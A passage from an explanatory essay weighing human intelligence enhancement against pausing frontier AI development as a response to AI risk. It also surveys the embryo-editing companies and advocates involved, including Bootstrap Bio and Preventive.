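Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't work while AI development continues. They say the first step is to shut down the frontier AI companies. People who dislike human enhancement can support the shutdown and argue about the rest later.

Others who want a pause have nearer goals. Lifland and colleagues call for the whole industry to stop or slow down substantially, followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, wants to pause progress on new AI methods until security and alignment are ready, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Such a pause could end as soon as researchers were ready, whereas a pause for enhancement has to last at least until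 the children have grown up. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause at all.

A pause also becomes harder to enforce over time. If the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system halved every two years as methods improved, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about six after 28 years, or 14 halvings. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but not six chips in a garage. To maintain the pause, governments would also have to slow the search for better methods, including the Blue research that Benson-Tilsen thinks they would struggle to detect.

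Research on enhancement could make a pause harder to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the discovery before anyone had enhanced a person. Millidge adds that the science needed to monitor and correct enhanced minds might also be enough to build an artificial one.

The plan can't replace control of AI. People of today's intelligence would have to stop the most capable AI projects, persuade rival countries to do the same, and maintain the agreement for decades before the first enhanced researcher could help. If they managed that, they would already have dealt with the most urgent part of the danger.

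Benson-Tilsen's best reply is that a pause has to be used to look for a lasting solution. He compares stopping AI without doing so to bailing out a leaking boat without mending the hull. Enhancement is one way to use the time, but it is slow, so anyone who wants it ready during a pause has to start early. However, people could also spend those years on ordinary alignment research or better ways to monitor AI, which would produce results sooner.

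### Who is working on it

Benson-Tilsen says he would rather be the third person working to speed up enhancement than the 3,000th working on AI safety. The figures are rhetorical, but few people work on enhancement. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which is not affiliated with the university, to argue for editing the genes of human embryos. Yudkowsky and Soares invite scientists, investors and policymakers to fill in a form and offer to introduce them to one another, but do not run their own research programme.

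The company closest to this aim was Bootstrap Bio. Its founders, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, argued in a 2023 essay that very few people are clever enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. Its early investors included Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates. Denecke told Mother Jones that the company had closed for lack of money.

Preventive has more money and a different stated aim, preventing inherited disease. It started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman and his husband.

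Some outsiders doubt that embryo-editing companies care mainly about disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says their only purpose is "baby improvement". Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, thinks investors interested in intelligence may end up steering the research, because the US government cannot fund work on embryo editing. Armstrong has described a future clinic that would grow thousands of eggs from a customer's skin or blood, screen and edit the embryos, and raise the chosen one in an artificial womb.

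Millidge puts spending on AI data centres at around a trillion dollars, more than 30,000 times Preventive's $30 million.
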